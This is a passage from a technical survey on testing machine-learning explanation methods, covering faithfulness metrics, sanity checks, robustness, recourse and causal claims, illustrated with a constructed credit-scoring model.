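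### Comparing predicted and actual changes

Infidelity, a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, takes the size of the scores into account:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I\cdot\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drop in output predicted from the explanation and the actual drop, over a chosen distribution of perturbations, so lower is better. A perturbation $I$ lists the amounts to subtract from the features of the input $x$, and $\phi$ is the list of scores. The predicted drop is $I\cdot\phi$, which multiplies each score by the amount subtracted from its feature and adds the results. The actual drop is $f(x)-f(x-I)$.

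The table works this out for the loan applicant who has all three inputs.

| Deleted | Actual drop | Predicted from Shapley values (4, 1, 1) | Squared error | Predicted from single-deletion scores (4, 2, 2) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Savings | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Address history | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Savings and address history | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

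Over the three single deletions, the mean squared error is 2/3 for the Shapley values and 0 for the single-deletion scores. If we add the joint deletion and keep the model and both explanations the same, the means become 0.5 and 1, and the Shapley values become the more faithful explanation.

No set of three scores gets all four rows right, because savings and address history would each need a score of 2 but would also have to add up to 2. The scores with the lowest mean squared error, 1/3, are 4, 4/3 and 4/3, which match neither of the explanations under test.

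Yeh and colleagues proved the general result behind this reversal, which is that several well-known attributions are each the best possible for a particular choice of perturbations. Single-deletion scores are best when the evaluator deletes one feature at a time, and the gradient is best when the evaluator changes one feature by a vanishingly small amount. Shapley values are best under a specific weighting of deletions of every size. With three inputs, that weighting treats all deletions of one or two inputs equally and requires the prediction for deleting all three to be exact. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best, so a supplier who reports low infidelity should say which perturbations it used. Single deletions are a sensible choice if applicants will want to know the effect of correcting one item on their record, but not if several items tend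 to change together.

Infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so the 0.5 above is not comparable with a figure for a different model. Evaluators also usually have to estimate it from random perturbations. Iselborn and colleagues found these estimates so noisy on the skin-lesion images that they used 640 model evaluations for infidelity and 40 for their own deletion-based measure.

### Randomizing the model's parameters

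A more basic test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) produced heatmaps for trained image classifiers, then replaced the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. They also randomized single layers while keeping the others intact. Randomizing weights removes what the network learned in them, so a heatmap that reflects that learning should change.

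A companion test uses a network trained on shuffled labels until it matched more than 95% of them. The network could do this only by memorizing the training examples, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces much the same heatmaps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the heatmaps cannot explain what the second network learned about the relation between pictures and labels.

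Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which builds a heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when they ignored the sign of each score, but dropped to zero almost immediately when they included it. A report that a method "passed" should therefore state which measure of similarity was used.

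Passing this test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. If someone replaced the 4 and the 2 in the lender's formula with random numbers, the Shapley values and the single-deletion scores would both change, so both methods pass and the test doesn't show which is more faithful. A method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass.

Failure is more informative, but it may also depend on the test pictures. If a picture contains only one object, the heatmaps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each picture contains more than one object and only one determines the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure is therefore a reason for caution with pictures like those in the earlier test, but it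 doesn't prove that the method ignores every model.

### Retraining without the top features

When accuracy falls after deletion, either the deleted features carried information or the model handled the damaged inputs badly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Sara Hooker and colleagues, separates these causes with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter ranks the pixels of every picture with the explanation method, replaces the highest-ranked share with an uninformative value in both the training and the test data, and trains a new network. Because the new network was trained on damaged pictures, if it is still less accurate, the missing pixels must have contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels.

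A test of the procedure, which removes features and retrains the model, used artificial data in which the informative features were known. Accuracy after retraining did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed, the point at which removal reached the informative ones.

ROAR's weakness is that it tests a new model. In the lender's files, savings and address history always occur together, so a model retrained without savings could use address history instead and predict just as well. A reader might wrongly conclude that savings did not matter to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR is better suited to finding which features carry information about the label than to finding which ones a particular model used.

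ROAR may also favour some heatmaps because of how they look. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A method could therefore improve its score by smoothing its heatmaps, without describing the model any better.

### Models whose reasoning is known

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by building a model whose workings they already know. Sundararajan and Najmi's function $y^2$ is a simple example. It doesn't use the input $x$, so giving $x$ any credit is a mistake if the scores are supposed to show what the function uses. The linear models that Iselborn and colleagues used and the pictures with several objects follow the same principle. This doesn't conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement, because the correct answer comes from how the model works, not from what people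 think it should do.

When researchers design the data but not the model, they have to confirm that the model learned what they intended. A network trained on pictures where a digit determines the label might have learned to use some other clue. They can check by changing only the digit.

The larger uncertainty is that a method that works on a simple model may not work on a complicated one. Many methods give correct explanations for linear models and differ only when features interact, so testing on a linear model helps catch bad methods but is little help in choosing among good ones.

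Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle whether an explanation is faithful to it. Everyone can see the lender's formula, but it doesn't determine whether savings should get a score of 1 or 2. Savings account for half of a two-point effect they share with address history, which supports a 1, but the applicant would lose both points without them, which supports a 2. The right score depends on what the reader will take it to mean.

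### Completeness and the limits of additive scores

One popular way to fix the meaning of the scores is to require that they add up, as Lundberg and Lee did for SHAP. An attribution method is complete if, for every model, input and baseline,

$$\sum_{j}\phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)],$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline, which can be a single reference input or a whole distribution such as the training data. With all three inputs at "no" as the reference, the lender's baseline score is 0 and the applicant's is 6. The Shapley values add up to 6 and are complete. The single-deletion scores add up to 8, because they count the shared two points twice.

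Completeness prevents double counting, but it does not guarantee that people can use the scores to answer their usual questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

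A constructed example shows the idea behind the proof. Two models score an applicant using only her income, which is £30,000, and the baseline is £20,000. Both give a score of 3 at the baseline and 5 at £30,000. Under model A, the score rises steadily between those incomes and keeps rising above £30,000. Under model B, it climbs to 6 at £28,000, then falls to 5 at £30,000 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the attribution to be 5 − 3 = 2 in both cases, so nobody could tell from the attribution whether earning a little more would help the applicant, as under model A, or hurt her, as under model B.

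The theorem generalizes this. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one feature varies within a neighbourhood of its current value. Let specificity be the probability of a correct answer when the first behaviour is present, and sensitivity the probability when the second is present, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

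Ignoring the model and guessing at random achieves equality, so the attribution has not improved on guessing. The result holds under these conditions:

- The user relies only on the attribution at that one input.
- The feature is continuous. The proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood, as model A and model B require.
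- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not.

The theorem therefore does not apply to the lender's original model, with its yes/no inputs and known formula. It is also a worst-case result, so a critic could object that networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two answers, the first of which is a proof that, in a very simple family of random one-feature models, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong local direction at least a quarter of the time.

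They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient did much better on some of the tabular tasks but were also near random on images.

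These results concern what users infer from the scores. A SHAP score of zero can be a feature's correct share of the difference from the baseline without showing that the model ignores the feature. Researchers do draw that inference. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

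For local questions, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In their example, the output cannot change faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for a few features but not for every pixel of an image.

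Another option is to score groups of features instead of scoring each feature separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to groups of features avoid it. The lender could similarly report 4 points for income and 2 points for savings and address history together, where the applicant loses the 2 points if either savings or address history is missing. These scores would give the right drop for every deletion.

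### Whether the metrics agree

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explanations from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Testing is less systematic in practice. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 35.3% used quantitative metrics, 23.5% had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

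A single metric isn't enough to test whether an explanation is faithful if another metric would give a different answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that several popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly, that the top method on one is often at the bottom on another, and that some results depend heavily on undocumented settings. It recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

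*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders, so the disagreement is not just noise. The proof uses a model with four yes/no inputs and an output of 20, and computes sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the two features with the highest scores. The model's output never falls when an input switches on, so the result does not depend on an unusual model.

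| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best on one metric. The evaluator calculates all three exactly, so collecting more data would not bring them together.

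Experiments on real models show a similar split. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports tests that intervened on each of 116 features extracted from a network's internal activations and measured the effect. In the experiment with a linear classifier, SHAP scores correlated moderately with the size of the effects (0.256) but not with their direction (−0.054), while the classifier's own weights did correlate with direction (0.410). The SHAP scores were therefore of some use for finding influential features, but not for working out how to push the output up or down.

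Researchers have tried to validate the metrics, usually by checking that they score explanations known to be good above random ones. Iselborn and colleagues included random scores and an edge detector for such a check. These checks can expose a broken metric, as they did with deletion tests of gradients, but they cannot show which of two working metrics measures the right thing.

*DeepFaith* (2025) puts ten faithfulness metrics into a common form and uses it to train a program that generates explanations. Good scores on those metrics would be weaker evidence of faithfulness for that program than for one developed without them.

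*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that the metrics differ because "accurate" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to interpret the explanation. People can read a list of feature scores as a prediction of what changing each feature would do, as a ranking of the features, or as a selection of the few that matter. The right test depends on which interpretation the explanation's users need.

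The paper applies this to credit. American lenders who refuse an application must state the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing them by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each have a Shapley value of 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for use of existing credit were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

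Ranking the reasons by single deletions would fix this notice but fail for a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one would not remove the penalty, so neither would be counted as a reason for it. The paper does not choose between the two rankings, but it gives a good reason to compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified rather than with an ideal customer, which is that the notice has to explain why the applicant was refused. A lender that requires faithful reasons should specify that comparison and decide whether a principal reason is a factor that contributed heavily to the refusal or one that the applicant would gain most by correcting.

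## Testing whether explanations are robust

After a lender decides what its stated reasons should mean, it still has to check whether those reasons depend on accidents, such as which random numbers the software drew. Researchers test for this under the names robustness, stability, consistency and reliability, often without distinguishing between four different checks. All four test the explanation, not how well the model performs when conditions change.

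| Check | What varies | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby inputs | The input, slightly | The model treats the two inputs differently, or the method exaggerates a small difference |
| Repeated runs | Only the random numbers that the method draws | The method took too few samples |
| Settings and methods | The baseline, the noise level or the whole method | The explanations answer different questions, or at least one is wrong |
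| Retrained models | The model, with about the same accuracy | The models rely on different features, or the method responds to irrelevant differences between them |

### Repeated runs

Repeated runs are a sensible first test, because random noise can spoil the other checks. LIME fits its linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same applicant can give different scores. The usual remedy is to take more samples, and the random error typically halves when the number of samples quadruples. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. For LIME on two tabular datasets, they used 3,000 altered copies per explanation. One of the datasets had only seven features, so they could run all 128 combinations and calculate the Shapley values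 exactly.

A supplier could also pass this check by fixing the random seed. Every run would then give the same explanation, but another seed would still give a different one. The requirement should therefore be that explanations agree across seeds.

### Nearby inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how fast an explanation changes as the input changes:

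$$\hat L(x)=\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for the input $x$, and $x'$ is an altered input at most $\epsilon$ away. The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. The result is called the local Lipschitz ratio. Sampling noise has to be dealt with first, because if noise alone moves a score by 0.6 between two inputs 0.01 apart, the ratio is already 60.

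Finding the maximum takes a search, and a longer search may find a larger value. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 runs of most explanation methods per input but only 40 of LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They still found that methods like these two, which work by altering the input, were less stable than gradient-based methods. Gradient-based methods could also be unstable. In one example, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the two versions looked the same. The model's probability for "bull mastiff" was 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, but the gradient heatmaps were very different.

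Yeh and colleagues leave out the division and record the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|.$$

Maximum sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are bounded, but the Lipschitz ratio may have no upper limit, because the gradient of a common type of neural network can change abruptly between inputs that are arbitrarily close together.

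Neither measure has a natural threshold for passing, and doubling every score doubles both measures. Subhash and colleagues describe versions that use percentage changes, which make it easier to compare methods whose scores differ in size, and a version that averages over the neighbourhood. The average suits ordinary measurement error, because a few unusual points can determine a maximum. The maximum is the better test if somebody might tamper with the input. Subhash and colleagues cite work on medical images in which an invisible change could move the heatmap away from a tumour without altering the prediction.

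### When an unstable explanation is correct

The function $f(x, y) = \max(x, y)$ returns the larger of its two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99) its gradient is (1, 0), because a slight increase in $x$ raises the output by the same amount and a slight change in $y$ has no effect. At (0.99, 1.00) the gradient is (0, 1). Both explanations are exact for small changes, and the output is 1.00 at both points. Yet each score in the explanation changes by 1 while each input changes by 0.01, a ratio of 100. With 0.999 in place of 0.99, the ratio would be 1,000. Maximum sensitivity would record a change in the explanation of about 1.41 in both cases.

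This is a counterexample to the view in *Properties of Explanations* that high stability is always desirable unless the prediction changes strongly, because the prediction does not change here.

At the other extreme, an explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect zero on both measures but gives no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues therefore pair maximum sensitivity with infidelity.

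SmoothGrad is a common way to make explanations steadier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. For the maximum function, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives scores of about (0.53, 0.47) at the first point and (0.47, 0.53) at the second. The ratio falls from 100 to about 6. The smoothed scores show that either input could easily be the larger one nearby, but they are no longer exact at the points themselves. At the first point, $y$ scores about 0.47 even though raising it by 0.005 has no effect.

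*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME always have a bounded Lipschitz ratio. The bound loosens as the noise shrinks and as the model's gradients grow, so adding noise can make either method more robust.

### Settings, baselines and input invariance

If the noise in the last example is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the smoothed scores return almost exactly to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither setting is wrong, since they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. SmoothGrad's other setting, the number of noisy copies, affects only precision, and the scores should stabilise as it rises. Subhash and colleagues write that explanations should ideally be insensitive to the method's settings. That is reasonable for the number of copies, but for the noise level it would be better to choose a value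 that suits the reader's question and report it.

The baseline is also a setting, and it can make an explanation depend on how the data were encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) consider a method unreliable if its explanations respond to factors that do not contribute to the prediction. They propose input invariance, the requirement that an explanation be only as sensitive to a transformation of the inputs as the model is.

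An explanation method can fail even on the constructed lender's formula, $f = 4a + 2bc$, where $a = 1$ means the applicant has a steady income and $a = 0$ means they don't. Suppose a programmer changes these codes to 0 and −1 and replaces $4a$ with $4(a + 1)$ to compensate. Every applicant still gets the same score. But for an applicant with a steady income, a simple attribution method that multiplies each input by its gradient attributes 1 × 4 = 4 to income under the old codes and 0 × 4 = 0 under the new ones. Using the gradient alone gives 4 in both cases.

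Kindermans and colleagues did the same to a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift, which left the weights and outputs unchanged. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produced identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated Gradients failed with an all-zero image as the baseline but passed with a black image, because the pixel value for black shifts with the data. But when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the heatmaps with either baseline.

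In the lender's case, Integrated Gradients would give income a score of 4 under both encodings if the baseline were "no steady income", whatever number each encoding used for it. A requirement should therefore define the baseline by its meaning.

### Different methods on the same model

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable between methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether their scores were positive or negative.

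The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The remaining two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

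They then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on criminal-justice records, credit records, news articles and photographs. They had already checked that more samples would make little difference, so random noise is unlikely to explain much of what they found:

- For a neural network trained on the criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants.
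- For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they scored whole regions of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The explanation methods generally disagreed more when there were more features, and they disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, and that the methods therefore go wrong in different ways.

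On the tabular data, the methods also disagreed for a simpler reason, which is that they measure different things. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but plain gradients disagreed with Integrated Gradients. Gradients describe the effect of a small change, whereas Integrated Gradients describes the difference from a baseline. In a constructed example, a linear model has weights of 3 and 1 on two features, and an applicant is 1 unit above the baseline on the first feature and 10 units above it on the second. The gradient gives the features scores of 3 and 1, so the first ranks higher, while Integrated Gradients gives them 3 and 10, so the second ranks higher. Both rankings are correct, so a disagreement does not prove that either method has failed.

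Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to say which one they would rely on, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility.

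The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements between explanations at work or did not know how to resolve them. The figure comes from 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. That sample is too small to generalize from, although the result fits the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which many respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

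Later work has tried to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective, so that developers can choose how much agreement they want. This may produce a model that is easier to explain, but it cannot show which method was right about the original model. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if neither can represent an interaction between features, so developers would still have to test the new model's explanations for faithfulness. The alternative is to decide first what the reader wants to know, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* recommends for choosing metrics, and then use a method that answers that question.

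### Retrained models with equal accuracy

Suppose the constructed lender trains its model three times and gets $4a + 2b$, $4a + 2c$ and $4a + 2bc$. In its files, savings ($b$) and a long address history ($c$) always occur together, so each person on file gets the same score from all three models. For an applicant with all three inputs, the Shapley values are (4, 2, 0), (4, 0, 2) and (4, 1, 1). Each explanation is correct for its own model, and a method that gave the same explanation each time would be wrong about at least two of the models.

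*Properties of Explanations* calls this kind of consistency desirable only if the models rely on similar relationships. The lender can check this by running the models on unusual applicants. Someone with a steady income and savings who has just moved house would score 6, 4 and 4 on the three models. Someone with a steady income and a long address history but no savings would score 4, 6 and 4. These two sets of scores show that all three models differ.

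Kindermans and colleagues describe an earlier requirement, implementation invariance, under which a method must give the same explanations for two networks if they give the same output for every possible input. If the explanations differed, the method would be responding to how the networks are built.

Differences between retrained models matter most to people who want to learn about borrowers. The lender's files cannot show whether savings or address history better predicts repayment, and an explanation of any one model would hide that uncertainty. The same concern applies to the internal features that researchers extract from language models, if retraining produces different ones.

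### Why explanations that offer recourse cannot always be robust

Recourse is a change a person could make that would improve their result. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can meet both of these reasonable requirements for every model: explanations always point to recourse where it exists, and similar people get similar explanations.

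Their definition of recourse is lenient. A person with input $x$ can move a distance of at most $\delta$ and is satisfied if the improvement reaches a threshold $\tau$. If any satisfactory points are within reach, the list of scores has to point towards one of them, but it does not matter which one or how large the scores are. Otherwise, the scores can be anything. Robustness requires only that the scores are continuous, with no jumps. Any method with a fixed upper limit on its Lipschitz ratio meets this condition.

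The theorem states that for any $\delta$ and $\tau$, and almost any measure of improvement based on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and certain to offer recourse. Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the proof with the model $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose someone can change $x$ by up to 2 and needs the output to rise by at least 1:

- If $x$ is below −0.75, only lowering it works, so the score must be negative.
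- If $x$ is above 0.75, only raising it works, so the score must be positive.
- In between, either direction works, so the score can have either sign but cannot be zero.

A continuous score that starts negative and ends positive must equal zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives the person no direction, even though two are available.

The paper's practical example is a constructed program that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. It was inspired by one of the researchers, who had repeatedly failed to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. When the person and the background are equally bright, lightening or darkening the background could get the picture accepted. But the gradient is zero at that point, so the gradient-based heatmaps were blank. LIME and SHAP did not help either. Depending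 on the version, they gave every pixel the same or nearly the same score, and changing all the pixels equally does not affect the contrast.

Counterfactual explanations have the opposite problem. They always offer recourse if it exists, but they can change abruptly when the input changes only slightly. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, and the explanation directs each person to the nearest point on the edge, two people on opposite sides of the centre would get opposite advice, however close together they are.

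This conflict does not arise for a linear classifier, or more generally for any model whose accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the region. The person's input then always has a single nearest accepted point, which shifts gradually as the input changes. The theorem also requires an input that can vary continuously, so it does not apply to the constructed lender's yes/no questions. But Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict for most models in practice, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with one squared term.

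They consider several ways round it:

- **Accept occasional jumps.** In simple classification, the inputs where the nearest accepted point is not unique take up no volume. Everyone near such an input is still affected, though, and in extreme cases that could be every user.
- **Use only very simple models.** This works, but Fokkema and colleagues think it too restrictive to be practical.
- **Explain in more abstract terms.** The photograph program could ask for more contrast, which is good advice whether the person lightens or darkens the background.
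- **List every direction that works.** In the $x^2$ example, the advice would change from "lower" to "lower or raise" and then to "raise". An option appears or disappears, but the advice never reverses between neighbours.

When the purpose is recourse, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, which seems right. An applicant can still act on advice that differs from a neighbour's, but consistent advice is useless if following it wouldn't change the decision. For the lender, a list of options is the most promising of the four, because it can show applicants a choice that a single set of scores would hide.

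### Whether robust explanations are more likely to be faithful

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that robustness should help researchers find explanations that accurately reflect a model's reasoning. They reason that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that requiring explanations to hold across runs and different kinds of input would eliminate some. Their position paper relies mainly on one earlier study for this claim.

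A weaker version has some support. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. In their experiments on handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient reduced maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But on a set of small colour photographs, smoothing left the gradient's sensitivity at 1.15 and reduced infidelity only from 15.99 to 13.94. Infidelity in these tests also measured the effect of large changes to the input, which a plain gradient is not meant to describe. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing what the explanation describes.

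Robustness is not sufficient for faithfulness, as the constant explanation shows. Guided Backpropagation, a less artificial example, passed the input invariance test, but its heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. The maximum function shows that robustness is not necessary for faithfulness either.

Another limit is that a reproducible explanation can still be ambiguous, as in an example from Lee and colleagues. One neuron in a translation model makes it choose a masculine form for "doctor" in Spanish. In the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit equally well. Only the first would suggest that the model is biased. Repeating the runs or making small changes to sentences like those in training would not show which interpretation is right. That requires testing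 a prediction of what the neuron will do when given a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another job. Lee and colleagues accept this, and call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an explanation.

Robustness tests are more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them, and they justify rejecting an explanation only after it has been compared with the model. If an explanation changes between nearby inputs, an evaluator should run the model on points between and around those inputs before blaming the explanation method.

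## Deciding which causal claim an explanation must support

Running a model on altered inputs shows how its output responds to each input, but readers often take the result to mean more. Suppose the lender in the constructed example tells an applicant that her savings added points to her score. She may conclude that savings make people more likely to repay, or that she could get a larger loan by saving more. Either conclusion may be wrong even if the explanation is accurate. A requirement that explanations be "causal" therefore has to specify which causal claim they must support.

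### Three claims and the evidence for each

Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, say that one variable has a causal effect on another if intervening to set the first to different values would change the probabilities of the second. Setting a variable is different from observing it. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, but giving people more chocolate would not increase the number of prizes. The correlation is probably due to prosperity, which is a confounder, a third variable that affects both.

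The definition fits three claims that people make with explanations:

| Claim | What someone would change | Evidence it needs | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| This input changed the model's output | A number entered into the model | Runs of the model on altered inputs | The model |
| This factor causes the outcome | The factor itself, such as people's savings | An experiment, or observed data plus causal assumptions | The world |
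| This action would change the result | One person's circumstances | The model, plus knowledge of how the action affects its other inputs | The model and the world |

Anyone with access to the model can check the first claim by repeating the run. Researchers can also make similar changes to a network's internal components. If the claim is false, the explanation method needs fixing.

Running the model more times cannot establish the second claim, because the model learned from records that may contain confounders, as with the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. If the claim is false, a better explanation method or a retrained model would not make it true, so whoever made the claim has to withdraw it.

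The third claim is about a person, who usually can't change one number without changing others. If the applicant takes a second job to build up savings, her income changes too. A method that ignores such side effects can give her bad advice even if it describes the model perfectly.

### What the published definitions refer to

Li and colleagues list causality among the properties that depend on the model's underlying rationale, which places it with the first claim. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also places it there, by redefining faithfulness as accurately attributing causality to the model. Under that definition, a separate requirement for causality adds little to a requirement for faithfulness.

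Lipton was concerned with the second claim. He described researchers who interpret models in the hope of learning about the natural world, for instance by finding an association between thalidomide and birth defects. He expected an interpretation only to suggest hypotheses, which scientists would then test by experiment.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition requires that a change predicted after a perturbation occur in the real system. It also concerns the world, but it is more demanding than Lipton's requirement, which was only for a hypothesis worth testing. If a person makes the perturbation, the definition also covers part of the third claim.

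An explanation of the lender's model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a long address history raises the score only because people who stay at one address tend to have secure jobs, and moving house doesn't affect whether anyone repays. An explanation that accurately reports how much address history adds to the score meets Li and colleagues' definition. It also gives Lipton's scientists a hypothesis, although their experiment would refute it. It fails Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition if the lender uses it to predict that an applicant who moves will become less likely to repay.

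### Credit for an input the model ignores

Even the first claim depends on how a method treats absent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with the function $f(x,y)=x$, where $y$ is an exact copy of $x$ in the data. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. They compare two versions of the Shapley value, which differ in the value $v(S)$ they assign when only the features in $S$ are present:

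$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The interventional version fixes the features in $S$ and draws the others, $X_{\bar S}$, from the whole dataset. The conditional version, which some papers call observational, draws them only from cases that match on $S$. For the input $x=y=1$, the values are:

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
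|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $y$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

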